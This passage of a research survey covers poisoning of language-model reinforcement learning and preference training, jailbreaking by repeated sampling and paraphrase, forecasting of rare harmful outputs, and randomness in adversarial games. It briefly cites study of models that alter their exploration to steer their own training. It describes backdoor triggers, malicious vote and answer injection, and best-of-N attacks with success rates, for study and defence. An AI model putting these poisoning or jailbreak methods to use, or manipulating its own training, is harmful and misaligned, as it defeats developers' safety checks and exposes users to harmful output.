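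This attack manipulates exploration by using poisoned prompts to change which answers the model samples. The program rewards some harmful answers because it checks only the solution to the task. Every score follows the program's rules, so checking the scores for errors wouldn't reveal the attack.

Guo and colleagues tested two general defences against attempts to bypass safety training and two designed for backdoors. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the attack succeeded 69% of the time without a defence and between 57% and 62% with one. The two backdoor defences worked much better when the attacker had planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, leaving success rates of 24% and 29%. All four defences protect a model that already has a backdoor. A filter on the training prompts might do better, since the trigger is a long instruction, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is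 easier to detect than a single word.

An attacker can also supply the trial answers directly. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised GRPO, in which participants who may not trust one another generate answers and share them for training. A malicious participant submits answers that reach the correct result but also contain something unwanted, such as an irrelevant phrase. GRPO applies one advantage to every token in an answer, so training reinforces the phrase along with the correct reasoning.

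When attackers supplied a quarter of the answers, honest participants' models were adding the phrase to almost every answer within about 40 rounds of training. A false equation appeared in about 90% of the relevant answers, and unwanted code in just over half. These tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters. The attack requires participants to accept answers from strangers, which a company training on its own machines doesn't need to do.

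Blagoev and colleagues tested two filters. One checks whether the shared model would be likely to write the submitted answer, which works best if all participants use the same model. The other has a second language model judge the answer. The filters stopped every attack except one, which taught models to write needlessly long answers. The filters couldn't tell these answers from legitimate long ones, but a length limit would contain the attack.

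The model could also interfere with its own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studies models that alter their exploration during training to influence its outcome.

### Votes from ordinary users

The attacker with the least access is a user who can write prompts and vote answers up or down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that if the provider trains on these votes, they can change what the model tells everyone else. The user can't edit an answer, but because the model's answers vary at random, the user can upvote the ones that contain a false claim. The attack manipulates both exploration and labels, because the user's prompts affect what the model samples and the votes determine what it learns from those samples.

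The researchers simulated the votes and trained models with 7 billion parameters. In the main test, 200 of 2,000 training records were malicious and promoted a false claim about an imaginary animal. The model chose the claim on as many as 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

The model was much less likely to make the claim when it had to write its own answer. With up to 5,000 records, of which as many as 40% were malicious, it reverted to what it had learned earlier. Even with 5,000 malicious records out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 malicious records. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

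Most of these results come from a training method that learns from single votes. When trained with DPO, which learns from pairs, the model chose the false claim in about 11% of the two-option questions and made it in 5% of open answers. The paper calls this comparable to the main result, although 11% is far below the main result's 65%.

Honest votes did little to reduce the effect of malicious ones. With 100 malicious records among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. The researchers think this is because ordinary votes are mostly about other subjects and so don't counteract the false claim. A claim that few other users ask about is like a rarely tried bandit arm, where a few false results can outweigh the honest evidence.

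OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users to train its models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* lists an additional reward signal based on these votes among several changes that may have contributed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that the company withdrew the update and said the changes had weakened its main reward signal. Nobody had attacked the model, but the episode suggests that votes can noticeably change a widely used system. It doesn't show that a few malicious users could do the same, because OpenAI may filter votes in ways that the 7-billion-parameter tests didn't reproduce.

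### Filtering, second raters and held-out tests

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a way to limit the damage from false labels. The method calculates the effect of flipping each label in advance. If the developer expects at most K flips, it removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effects, without trying to work out which labels are false. A gentler version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

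They tested both versions on 160,000 comparisons, 48,000 (30%) of them flipped by the attacker. They describe this as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest effects, the trained policy's divergence from one trained on clean data was 0.155 without a defence, 0.018 with removal and 0.064 with reduced weights. The defences helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular policy. When combined with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, the defences reduced the divergence by 9% and 5% compared with the penalty alone.

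The method can discard useful data because it removes the comparisons with the largest differences between the two answers' features, which can be very informative. In tests with fewer flipped labels, the loss of good data sometimes outweighed the benefit. The guarantee also fails if the attacker flips more than K labels, much as a bandit algorithm's guarantee fails when the attack exceeds its assumed budget. The theory covers only log-linear models, and the tests on other models were preliminary.

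Asking a second person to rate the same answers could catch an annotator who prefers harmful ones. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the answers to it. Rando and Tramèr suggest separating the two jobs, but they didn't measure how much this would help. Honest raters also disagree, so a developer would have to look for annotators who disagree with others unusually often.

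A second rater is less useful against attacks that leave the preference labels correct. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes such an attack on models that process both images and text. The attacker alters training images but leaves the preferences unchanged, so another rater would probably confirm them. Automatic filters that compared the images' features also struggled to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

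Tests on examples kept out of training often miss a backdoor because those examples don't contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr's reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary test examples even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. In Guo and colleagues' study, poisoned models' safety scores without the trigger were within about half a percentage point of those for models trained on clean data.

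Testing each stage of training separately can also mislead. The backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues had planted earlier seemed to disappear after reinforcement learning with clean feedback, but poisoned feedback could bring it back. They recommend assessing the whole sequence of stages. Such an assessment helps only if the tests include the trigger or something close to it, and the developer usually doesn't know the trigger.

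Pre-release tests can miss even a problem that needs no trigger to appear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the GPT-4o episode, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a trial with users had gone well. Such trials measure, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which OpenAI had also used as a reward in training. A model that has learned to win votes will tend to do well in such a trial, whether the training votes came from honest users or from an attacker.

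## Temperature and repeated sampling in language models

A safety test can also miss a harmful answer because the model didn't happen to write it during the test. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but often leaves them possible, so a model that refuses a request may comply when someone sends the same request again. An attacker can exploit this without access to the training data or the feedback, by resending the request until one of the answers is useful.

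It is easy to confuse three claims about this:

- A higher temperature weakens a model's safeguards.
- More draws find more failures, even at a fixed temperature.
- Developers test models at different settings from the ones people use.

Any of these can be true without the others. The evidence is strongest for the second, while the first holds for only some models and requests.

### How the settings change a rare token's chance

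Suppose a model is about to write the first token of its reply to a harmful request. Tokens A (probability 0.9) and B (0.099) each begin a refusal, and token C (0.001) begins a harmful answer. The first token matters because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, a finding that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds on.

Applying the temperature formula described earlier gives:

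| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.243 | 0.024 |

C comes up about once in 820,000 draws at temperature 0.5 and once in 41 at temperature 2. A test at the lower temperature would give almost no information about behavior at the higher one.

Truncation can remove C. With top-p sampling at 0.99, A and B have a combined probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, so the procedure drops C and no number of draws can select it. At temperature 2, their combined probability is 0.976, so C remains available if the software applies the temperature before it truncates. The same truncation setting can therefore block a token at one temperature and allow it at another.

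A higher temperature doesn't always favour the harmful answer. If C had a probability of 0.9 and a single refusal token had 0.1, a temperature of 2 would reduce C's probability to 0.75. Raising the temperature moves probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, so it can make a refusal less likely when the model usually refuses and more likely when it seldom does.

### What repetition does

If an answer has probability p in each draw and the draws are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in N draws is

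1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model gives a bad answer with probability 0.001 on each independent draw, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 10% after 100 draws, 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000. A tester who draws one answer has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even 300 good answers in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 1% of the time would pass that test about 1 time in 20.

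The same arithmetic applies when many people each ask once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a service with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm in each. It would produce one harmful answer a day on average, although about 37% of days would pass without any. These calculations hold only if the random numbers are fair, and an attacker who controlled them wouldn't have to rely on chance.

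Angell and colleagues measured the effect on five models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round its safety training, and compared one answer per request at temperature 0 with 10,000 at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
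| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of draws. But the share also rose steadily as the researchers drew more answers at the same temperature, which is direct evidence for the second claim. The models' safety ranking can also change with the number of draws. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples but less safe after about 1,000 draws per request.

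An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 draws. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. The judge's error rate can't have been that high on Olmo's answers, because it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests. The error rate may have been higher for other models, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

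### Whether a higher temperature weakens safeguards

Temperature attracted attention as a weakness after a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. According to *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the study's main finding was that changing the temperature alone could bypass open models' safety training. An attacker needed only control of the sampling settings, which anyone who runs an open model has.

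Howard and colleagues tested seven newer open models on 2,650 requests. They recorded which requests each model refused at temperature 0, then drew ten answers to each at several higher temperatures. Truncation kept most of the text coherent. At the highest temperature, an average of 91.9% of sampled answers to these requests were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models.

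That result describes single draws, so it supports the first claim. With ten draws, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused requests got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, depending on the model. This second figure reflects both temperature and repetition. About half of the test requests were ones a model should answer, and models sometimes refuse those by mistake, so neither figure is a rate of harm.

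In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five seeds at each temperature. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label varied between seeds for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The other three models also became less consistent as temperature rose.

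Although refusals were less predictable at temperature 1, the models complied fully with only 3.0% of requests, the lowest rate at any of the four settings. Larsen suggests that answers at this temperature may be less coherent and therefore unhelpful. The shift of probability away from likely answers could also contribute, by reducing compliance with requests that the models usually fulfilled. Llama, for example, complied fully with requests for copyrighted text 46% of the time, and these requests accounted for much of its inconsistency.

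Even at temperature 0, where sampling adds no randomness, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistent labelling by the judge.

### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Writers may want a high temperature because it gives more varied stories, so Howard and colleagues looked for a way to keep that variety without losing refusals. In their method, the model begins its reply at temperature 0. If the reply starts like a refusal, the model finishes it and the user gets it. Otherwise, the method discards the opening and samples a new reply at the high temperature.

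At the highest temperature, this method raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for other replies, because a few tokens usually show that a reply isn't a refusal. At least 98.1% of the requests that the model would answer at temperature 0 still went to ordinary high-temperature sampling. Some methods that screened the request instead sent as many as 77% of such requests to temperature 0 on one test set, which removed the variety in the replies.

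The method can only preserve refusals that the model makes at temperature 0. If the model's most likely reply is harmful, the method does not stop it. Anyone running an open model can also leave out the check, so the method mainly suits companies that run models for their users.

### Luck in the input

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully protect a model from repeated attempts, because an attacker can vary the request instead. Vega and colleagues tested this on 17 models with 450 harmful requests. They made 25 random changes to each request, such as altering a few characters. They had the model choose the most likely token every time, so any variation in the answers came from the input.

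The random changes raised the success rate by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points for Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, all of which had safety training. The attacker doesn't need feedback from the model or have to search for a clever wording. Larger models tended to be safer, but the medium-sized Phi 3 was less safe than the small one.

Vega and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the share of flagged answers exceeded a threshold, which they chose using human labels on 1,220 examples. If one flagged answer in 25 had been enough, a single mistake by the judge could have turned a failed attack into a success. Angell and colleagues counted any flagged answer, so the two sets of figures are harder to compare.

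They then turned sampling back on and compared 25 random answers to the original request with 25 answers to randomly changed versions of it. Changing the request usually made the attack less successful than sampling alone, but one type of change made it more successful for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

Ordinary rewording can matter even more than random errors. Angell and colleagues used another language model to paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. Testing a single wording, even thousands of times, can therefore greatly underestimate the risk from people who word the same request differently.

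### Estimating a rare answer's probability

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute. In a sample of 500, an answer with probability 0.0001 has only a 5% chance of appearing, so a tester would usually estimate its probability as zero. Angell and colleagues address this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events.

They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts with the weight

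(original model's probability of the answer) / (altered model's probability of the answer)

and harmless answers count as zero. The average over all the draws is the estimate. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 draws, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001.

In tests on harmful requests, flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling to reach matching estimates. It requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it produces some of them very rarely, a small sample will probably miss them and the estimate will usually be too low.

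### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. If n different requests have probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few risky requests can account for most of this total. If 999 requests have a one-in-a-million chance each and one has a 10% chance, the total is about 10.1%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on predicting the riskiest requests.

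They found that if a request's probability is written as 10 to the power of −k, the k of the riskiest request shrinks by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For example, in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% might have probabilities of at least one in a million (k = 6), and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (k = 4). Each step multiplies k by two thirds, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a k of about 2.7, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a probability of about 1.7%.

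Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them, using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest single request were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests underestimated that request's risk 72% of the time.

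Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes less computation than estimating the probability of any harmful answer. The method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual requests can skew its forecasts. It also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, which would not hold for an attacker who learns from earlier failures.

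Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who make many attempts at the same request, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Each attempt can vary the wording as well as the answer. Their formula predicts how many requests still resist after N attempts from the results of n attempts:

share resisting after N = (share resisting after n) × (n/N)^α

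The number α describes how much the requests differ in difficulty, and it is small when many have success probabilities near zero. If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should resist 1,000. If all the requests were equally difficult, only 0.4¹⁰, or 0.01%, would resist 1,000 attempts. Assuming equal difficulty would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of further attempts.

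Using 100 attempts per request, the formula predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts much more accurately than a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues report its average error as 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. They also found that the attack that does better on the first attempt doesn't always do better later. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

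If truncation or a filter always removes the harmful answers to a request, an attacker will never get one by repeating it. The formula implies that every request eventually yields a harmful answer with enough attempts, so its predictions far beyond the tested number of attempts need caution.

### Which settings users still control

Many benchmarks draw a single answer to each request, often at temperature 0, while people use models at other settings. This difference matters for open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen found that one answer from this model agreed with the verdict from repeated samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends between one and ten samples, depending on the temperature, which is enough to find a model's usual decision. However, ten samples have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs, on average, once in 1,000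 answers.

Users of commercial models now have fewer sampling controls:

- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p settings unless they have turned off reasoning, the work a model does before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow users to turn it off. Some other models in the family, including GPT-6 Luna, do.
- Anthropic returns an error if a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores all three settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts changes, since Anthropic's *Release notes* from late 2026 describe a side effect of making them.
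- Google ignores custom values on two of its smaller models, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash*. Google also tells developers to delete the settings from their requests.

These rules stop users from weakening refusals by raising the temperature on those models. They also make it easier for a company to test a model at the settings its customers will get, though they don't prove that it does. Users can still vary how much a model reasons, for example with the "effort" setting described in Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Angell and colleagues left reasoning models to later work, so their results don't show whether effort affects how often rare failures occur.

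Fixed sampling settings don't stop anyone from repeating a request. Usage limits slow this down, and Anthropic counts declined requests towards a customer's limit. It also runs separate safety classifiers with Claude Opus 5.5, including one for biology and one for cybersecurity. If a classifier caught 99% of harmful answers and its misses were independent, a harmful answer that the model produces with probability 0.001 would get through with probability 0.00001. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would fall from 63% to 1%. But a classifier that misses one harmful answer may well miss similar ones, so an attacker who finds a gap could keep using it.

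## How much unpredictability an agent needs against an opponent

Exp3 and similar bandit learners are safer when the adversary can't predict their random choices. If those choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, the protection lasts only while the adversary can't work out the generator's output. Researchers studying repeated games have asked how much true randomness a player needs against such an adversary, often using the simple game of matching pennies.

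### Matching pennies

In each round, an agent and its opponent choose heads or tails at the same time. The opponent wins one unit from the agent if the choices match and loses one unit to the agent if they differ. Both see every past choice.

An agent that alternates between heads and tails loses every round once the opponent notices. If the agent instead plays heads at random 60% of the time, the opponent can win an average of 0.2 units per round by always playing heads. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose, the opponent wins half the rounds on average whatever it plays, so its average gain is zero. The agent has to keep the flip private, because an opponent who saw the result before choosing would win every time.

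In matching pennies, if both players toss a fair coin in every round, neither can gain by switching to another strategy. This makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and it is the game's only one. Each player uses one random bit per round, or 10,000 bits for 10,000 rounds.

### Why a short seed runs out

Suppose the agent instead uses a PRNG with a random 32-bit seed. The opponent knows the program but not the seed, and has unlimited computing power. There are about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and each one determines the agent's whole sequence of moves. In every round, the opponent computes the next move for each seed that fits the moves so far, and predicts the move that most of these seeds produce.

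Whenever the opponent's prediction is wrong, the agent's move rules out at least half of the remaining seeds. After 32 errors, only one seed is left, and the opponent predicts every later move correctly. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent wins at least 9,968 and gains at least 9,936 units. With a k-bit seed, the opponent makes at most k errors, however long the game lasts.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that the opponent does even better on average. If the remaining seeds are evenly split, its prediction is wrong half the time, but the agent's move halves the list either way. The expected number of errors is therefore at most k/2, or 16 for a 32-bit seed.

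The same proof shows how much an agent loses by having too few random bits. If the agent has (1 − γ)n bits for n rounds, the opponent can win an average of at least γ units per round. With 9,000 bits for 10,000 rounds, that is at least 0.1 units per round. The agent can limit its average loss to 0.1 units by tossing a coin in each of the first 9,000 rounds and playing a fixed pattern in the last 1,000.

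An agent needs fewer random bits if later rounds count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible total gain is 100 units, even in a game that never ends. If the agent tosses a coin for 459 rounds and then follows a fixed pattern, the remaining rounds are worth less than one unit in total.

### Opponents with limited computing power

The computation needed to check every seed depends on the seed's length. A machine that tested a billion seeds per second would get through all the 32-bit seeds in about four seconds. A machine a billion times faster would need about ten trillion years to get through all the 128-bit seeds.

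A long seed doesn't protect the agent if the opponent can predict the generator's output without trying every seed, as with a linear congruential generator that outputs its whole internal state. The agent needs a generator for which no practical shortcut of this kind exists.

Whether such generators exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm can compute f(x), but no efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

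Budinich and Fortnow proved that when both players must use efficient strategies, approximate equilibria with few random bits exist if and only if one-way functions exist. "Few" means n^δ bits for n rounds, for any δ above zero. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take 1,000 bits. In an approximate equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a tiny amount per round by switching to another efficient strategy. The theorem holds for sufficiently long games, but it gives neither a minimum length nor a number of random bits that is safe in practice.

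One direction of the proof uses a 1999 result by Håstad and colleagues that one-way functions can be turned into generators whose output no efficient test can tell from true coin tosses. If an efficient opponent could beat an agent that uses such a generator, anyone could test a sequence by playing it against that opponent and checking who wins a particular round. The opponent would win more than half the time against the generator but exactly half the time against true coin tosses. This would be an efficient test that tells the two apart, which contradicts the assumption that no such test exists.

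Conversely, if there are no one-way functions, no such generator exists. Yao's 1982 theorem then gives an efficient predictor that guesses some move of a short-seed strategy correctly more than half the time. A player who isn't already winning can gain by using this predictor, so the strategies aren't in equilibrium.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so the security of cryptographic generators rests on an assumption, though decades of failed attempts to break the leading candidates support it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) lists the question of whether computational hardness supports secure cryptography among the field's fundamental unresolved problems.

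An agent can also make up for a short seed with more computing time. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under a further assumption about hard problems, a few times log n random bits are enough against an opponent whose running time stays below a fixed power of n. An agent with M · log₂ n bits has n^M possible seeds. If M is large enough, the opponent doesn't have time to try them all, but the agent's generator then takes longer to run than the opponent is allowed.

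### Other games and the size of the advantage

Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended the analysis from matching pennies to all repeated two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that, without limits on computing power, if a player needs at least β random bits for an equilibrium of a single round, that player needs at least nβ for an equilibrium of n rounds.

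Players whose interests partly coincide may need far less randomness. In one of the paper's examples, both players earn 3 per round by cooperating, and either can get 6 in one round by cheating. The other can retaliate by holding the cheater to −3 or less in every later round. The players can cooperate until the last round, where each tosses one coin to choose a move and gets zero on average. A player who cheats before then gains 3 in that round but loses at least 3 afterward, so neither player benefits from cheating. One random bit per player is enough however long the game lasts, and all the earlier moves can be predictable without harm.

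Hubáček and colleagues also asked what an efficient opponent could win if one-way functions didn't exist. They adapted a learning method from Naor and Rothblum's *Learning to Impersonate* (2006), which studied how an eavesdropper could learn to imitate one of two people who share a secret. In the game, the agent's seed corresponds to the secret. The opponent plays safely while it watches the agent, then uses what it has learned to predict one move and respond to it.

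This gives the opponent a reliable gain in only one round, so its guaranteed average gain is a constant divided by n. In matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, that is at most 0.0001 units per round. By contrast, an opponent with unlimited computing power can average more than 0.99 units per round against an agent that uses a 32-bit seed. Hubáček and colleagues left open whether an efficient opponent could win a constant amount per round against any agent whose random bits grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

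Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, proved that without one-way functions, an efficient learner can predict such a source well at nearly all stages of a long enough sequence. This suggests that the opponent could win at a constant rate against an agent that reads its moves from a PRNG and ignores what the opponent does. But the theorem covers a learner that only watches, whereas in a game the agent may respond to the opponent's moves, so the general question seems to remain open.

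Other work studies how much randomness a player has rather than how much computing power. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023) traces this research back to Neyman and Okada, who worked out in 2000 what a player with limited randomness can guarantee against an unrestricted one in a long zero-sum game. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) studied how quickly that guarantee approaches its long-run value as the number of rounds grows.

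### Looking random and staying secret

A sequence can look random and still be easy to predict. The binary digits of π pass ordinary statistical tests, but an opponent who recognises them can compute every later digit. A cryptographic generator with a secret seed gives stronger protection, since an opponent with limited computing power can't predict its output if the computational problem it relies on is as hard as assumed. Only fresh, private coin tosses are unpredictable even to an opponent with unlimited computing power.

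An agent might also try to keep its program secret. The seed-counting argument still applies if the opponent treats the unknown program as part of the seed. With an 8,000-bit program and a 32-bit seed, an opponent with unlimited computing power would make at most 8,032 errors. That could be most of a 10,000-round game, but in a million rounds the opponent would still win more than 99%. The learner that Hirahara and Nanashima describe doesn't need to know the program either, so without one-way functions, even an efficient opponent could overcome this secrecy. In practice, many agents use the same few public generators, and replacing a leaked seed is much easier than replacing a program.

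The seed must also be hard to guess. If a program sets its seed from the time of day in whole seconds, there are only 86,400 possibilities. The opponent then makes at most 16 errors, even if the program stores the seed as a 128-bit number.

A developer can make an experiment repeatable without making the agent predictable during play by choosing a fresh random seed, keeping it private during the game, and publishing it afterwards. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, used fixed seeds to make games between language models reproducible, but showed each random choice only to the model that could use it.

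### Language models asked to choose at random

A language model may need a separate random number generator even though a PRNG already picks each token of its answer. That sampling affects the model's choice only if the model assigns substantial probability to several options. If its reasoning has settled on "heads", the next token will almost always be "heads".

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini did so every time, and Luna chose the other letter in 6 of 960 answers. Across nine stated probabilities, the models' frequencies differed from those probabilities by an average of 15 to 19 percentage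 points.

Choices that looked balanced overall could still follow a pattern. When instructed to choose a particular letter with 50% probability, Gemini chose it 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when that letter came first in the list of options and 67% when it came second. An opponent who knew the order could exploit this.

Showing the models their earlier choices brought five of the six close to an even split between the two letters, but made their next choice easier to guess. These five switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent in matching pennies could predict a switch every time and usually be right. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do this in about 12 of 48.

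The models also made poor random strings. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), Guo, Lv and colleagues asked six models for strings drawn evenly from 95 characters and collected 16,000 characters from each. All six favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its supposedly independent strings with the same eight characters. They also cite a 2025 study by Karanjai and colleagues in which the best language model passed fewer than a third of a standard set of randomness tests, while Python's generators passed more than 87%.

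To reduce the bias, Guo and colleagues had a model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character comes later in a fixed order, and a 0 otherwise. If both strings share the same bias and are independent, either character is equally likely to come later, so much of the bias cancels out. By the paper's main measure, the method gave more accurate distributions than asking for a number directly, in all 25 combinations of model and distribution.

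Strings from an ordinary program worked even better in every setting where the researchers compared them. The researchers warn against using the two-string method for security because someone with enough access to the model or knowledge of the prompt could predict its output.

### Giving the model an outside source of randomness

Access to a random number generator largely fixes models' difficulty in following stated probabilities. When Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, they used it in almost every decision. Their average error fell to between 1 and 3 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

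The tool helped less when the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. Foster had them play a version of matching pennies in which one of the two ways to match earned a reward up to four times as large as the other. In equilibrium, the player who wants to match should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent's rewards haven't changed and the opponent can exploit any bias by avoiding the more likely match. Without the tool, the reasoning models chose the option with the largest reward 95% to 99.7% of the time. An opponent who expected this could leave them with the smallest reward almost every time. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96% of human players made the same choice.

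Some models worked out the correct probabilities but then picked one option instead of randomizing. Gemma 4 did this in all 16 replies that Foster read. When the prizes for matching were unequal, it used the random-number tool in only 7% of decisions. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning used the tool in 94% of such decisions, but in one of the two roles its choices were still far from the equilibrium probabilities.

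To measure what an opponent could gain, Foster found the best reply to half of each model's answers and tested it on the other half. Even when the models could use the tool, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of them. It had no statistically detectable advantage against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool in most decisions. The models made only one-off decisions with imaginary money, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do against an opponent that adapted over many rounds.

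Yang found a similar reluctance in five older models. Each side had seven horses of different speeds and raced each horse once, with the faster horse winning the round. Choosing at random among the remaining horses was an equilibrium strategy. Every round, the software privately offered each model a random choice. The weaker models mostly ignored it, while the stronger ones followed it mainly when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models went back to choosing deliberately, which can help against a predictable opponent but makes the model itself easier to predict. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

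Foster suggests that when the right probabilities are known, the user should give them to the model along with a random number generator, instead of leaving the strategy to the model. The opponent must still not be able to predict or alter the generator's output. Attackers have compromised real generators without solving the hard problems their security depends on.

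## Tampered and recovered random numbers in machine learning

The best-known compromised random number generator is Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted as a standard. Its output looked random, but anyone who knew the secret behind its design could predict it. As Dahiya and colleagues recount, Dual EC appeared in a draft standard in 2004, and by 2005 researchers doubted that it was sound. The security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE encryption library. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a project, Bullrun, to covertly weaken encryption standards.

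An attacker who tampers with a machine-learning system's random numbers changes what the system does. An attacker can also work out the seed from the system's output, which doesn't change the system but may reveal how it produced that output or what it will do next.

### False safety certificates

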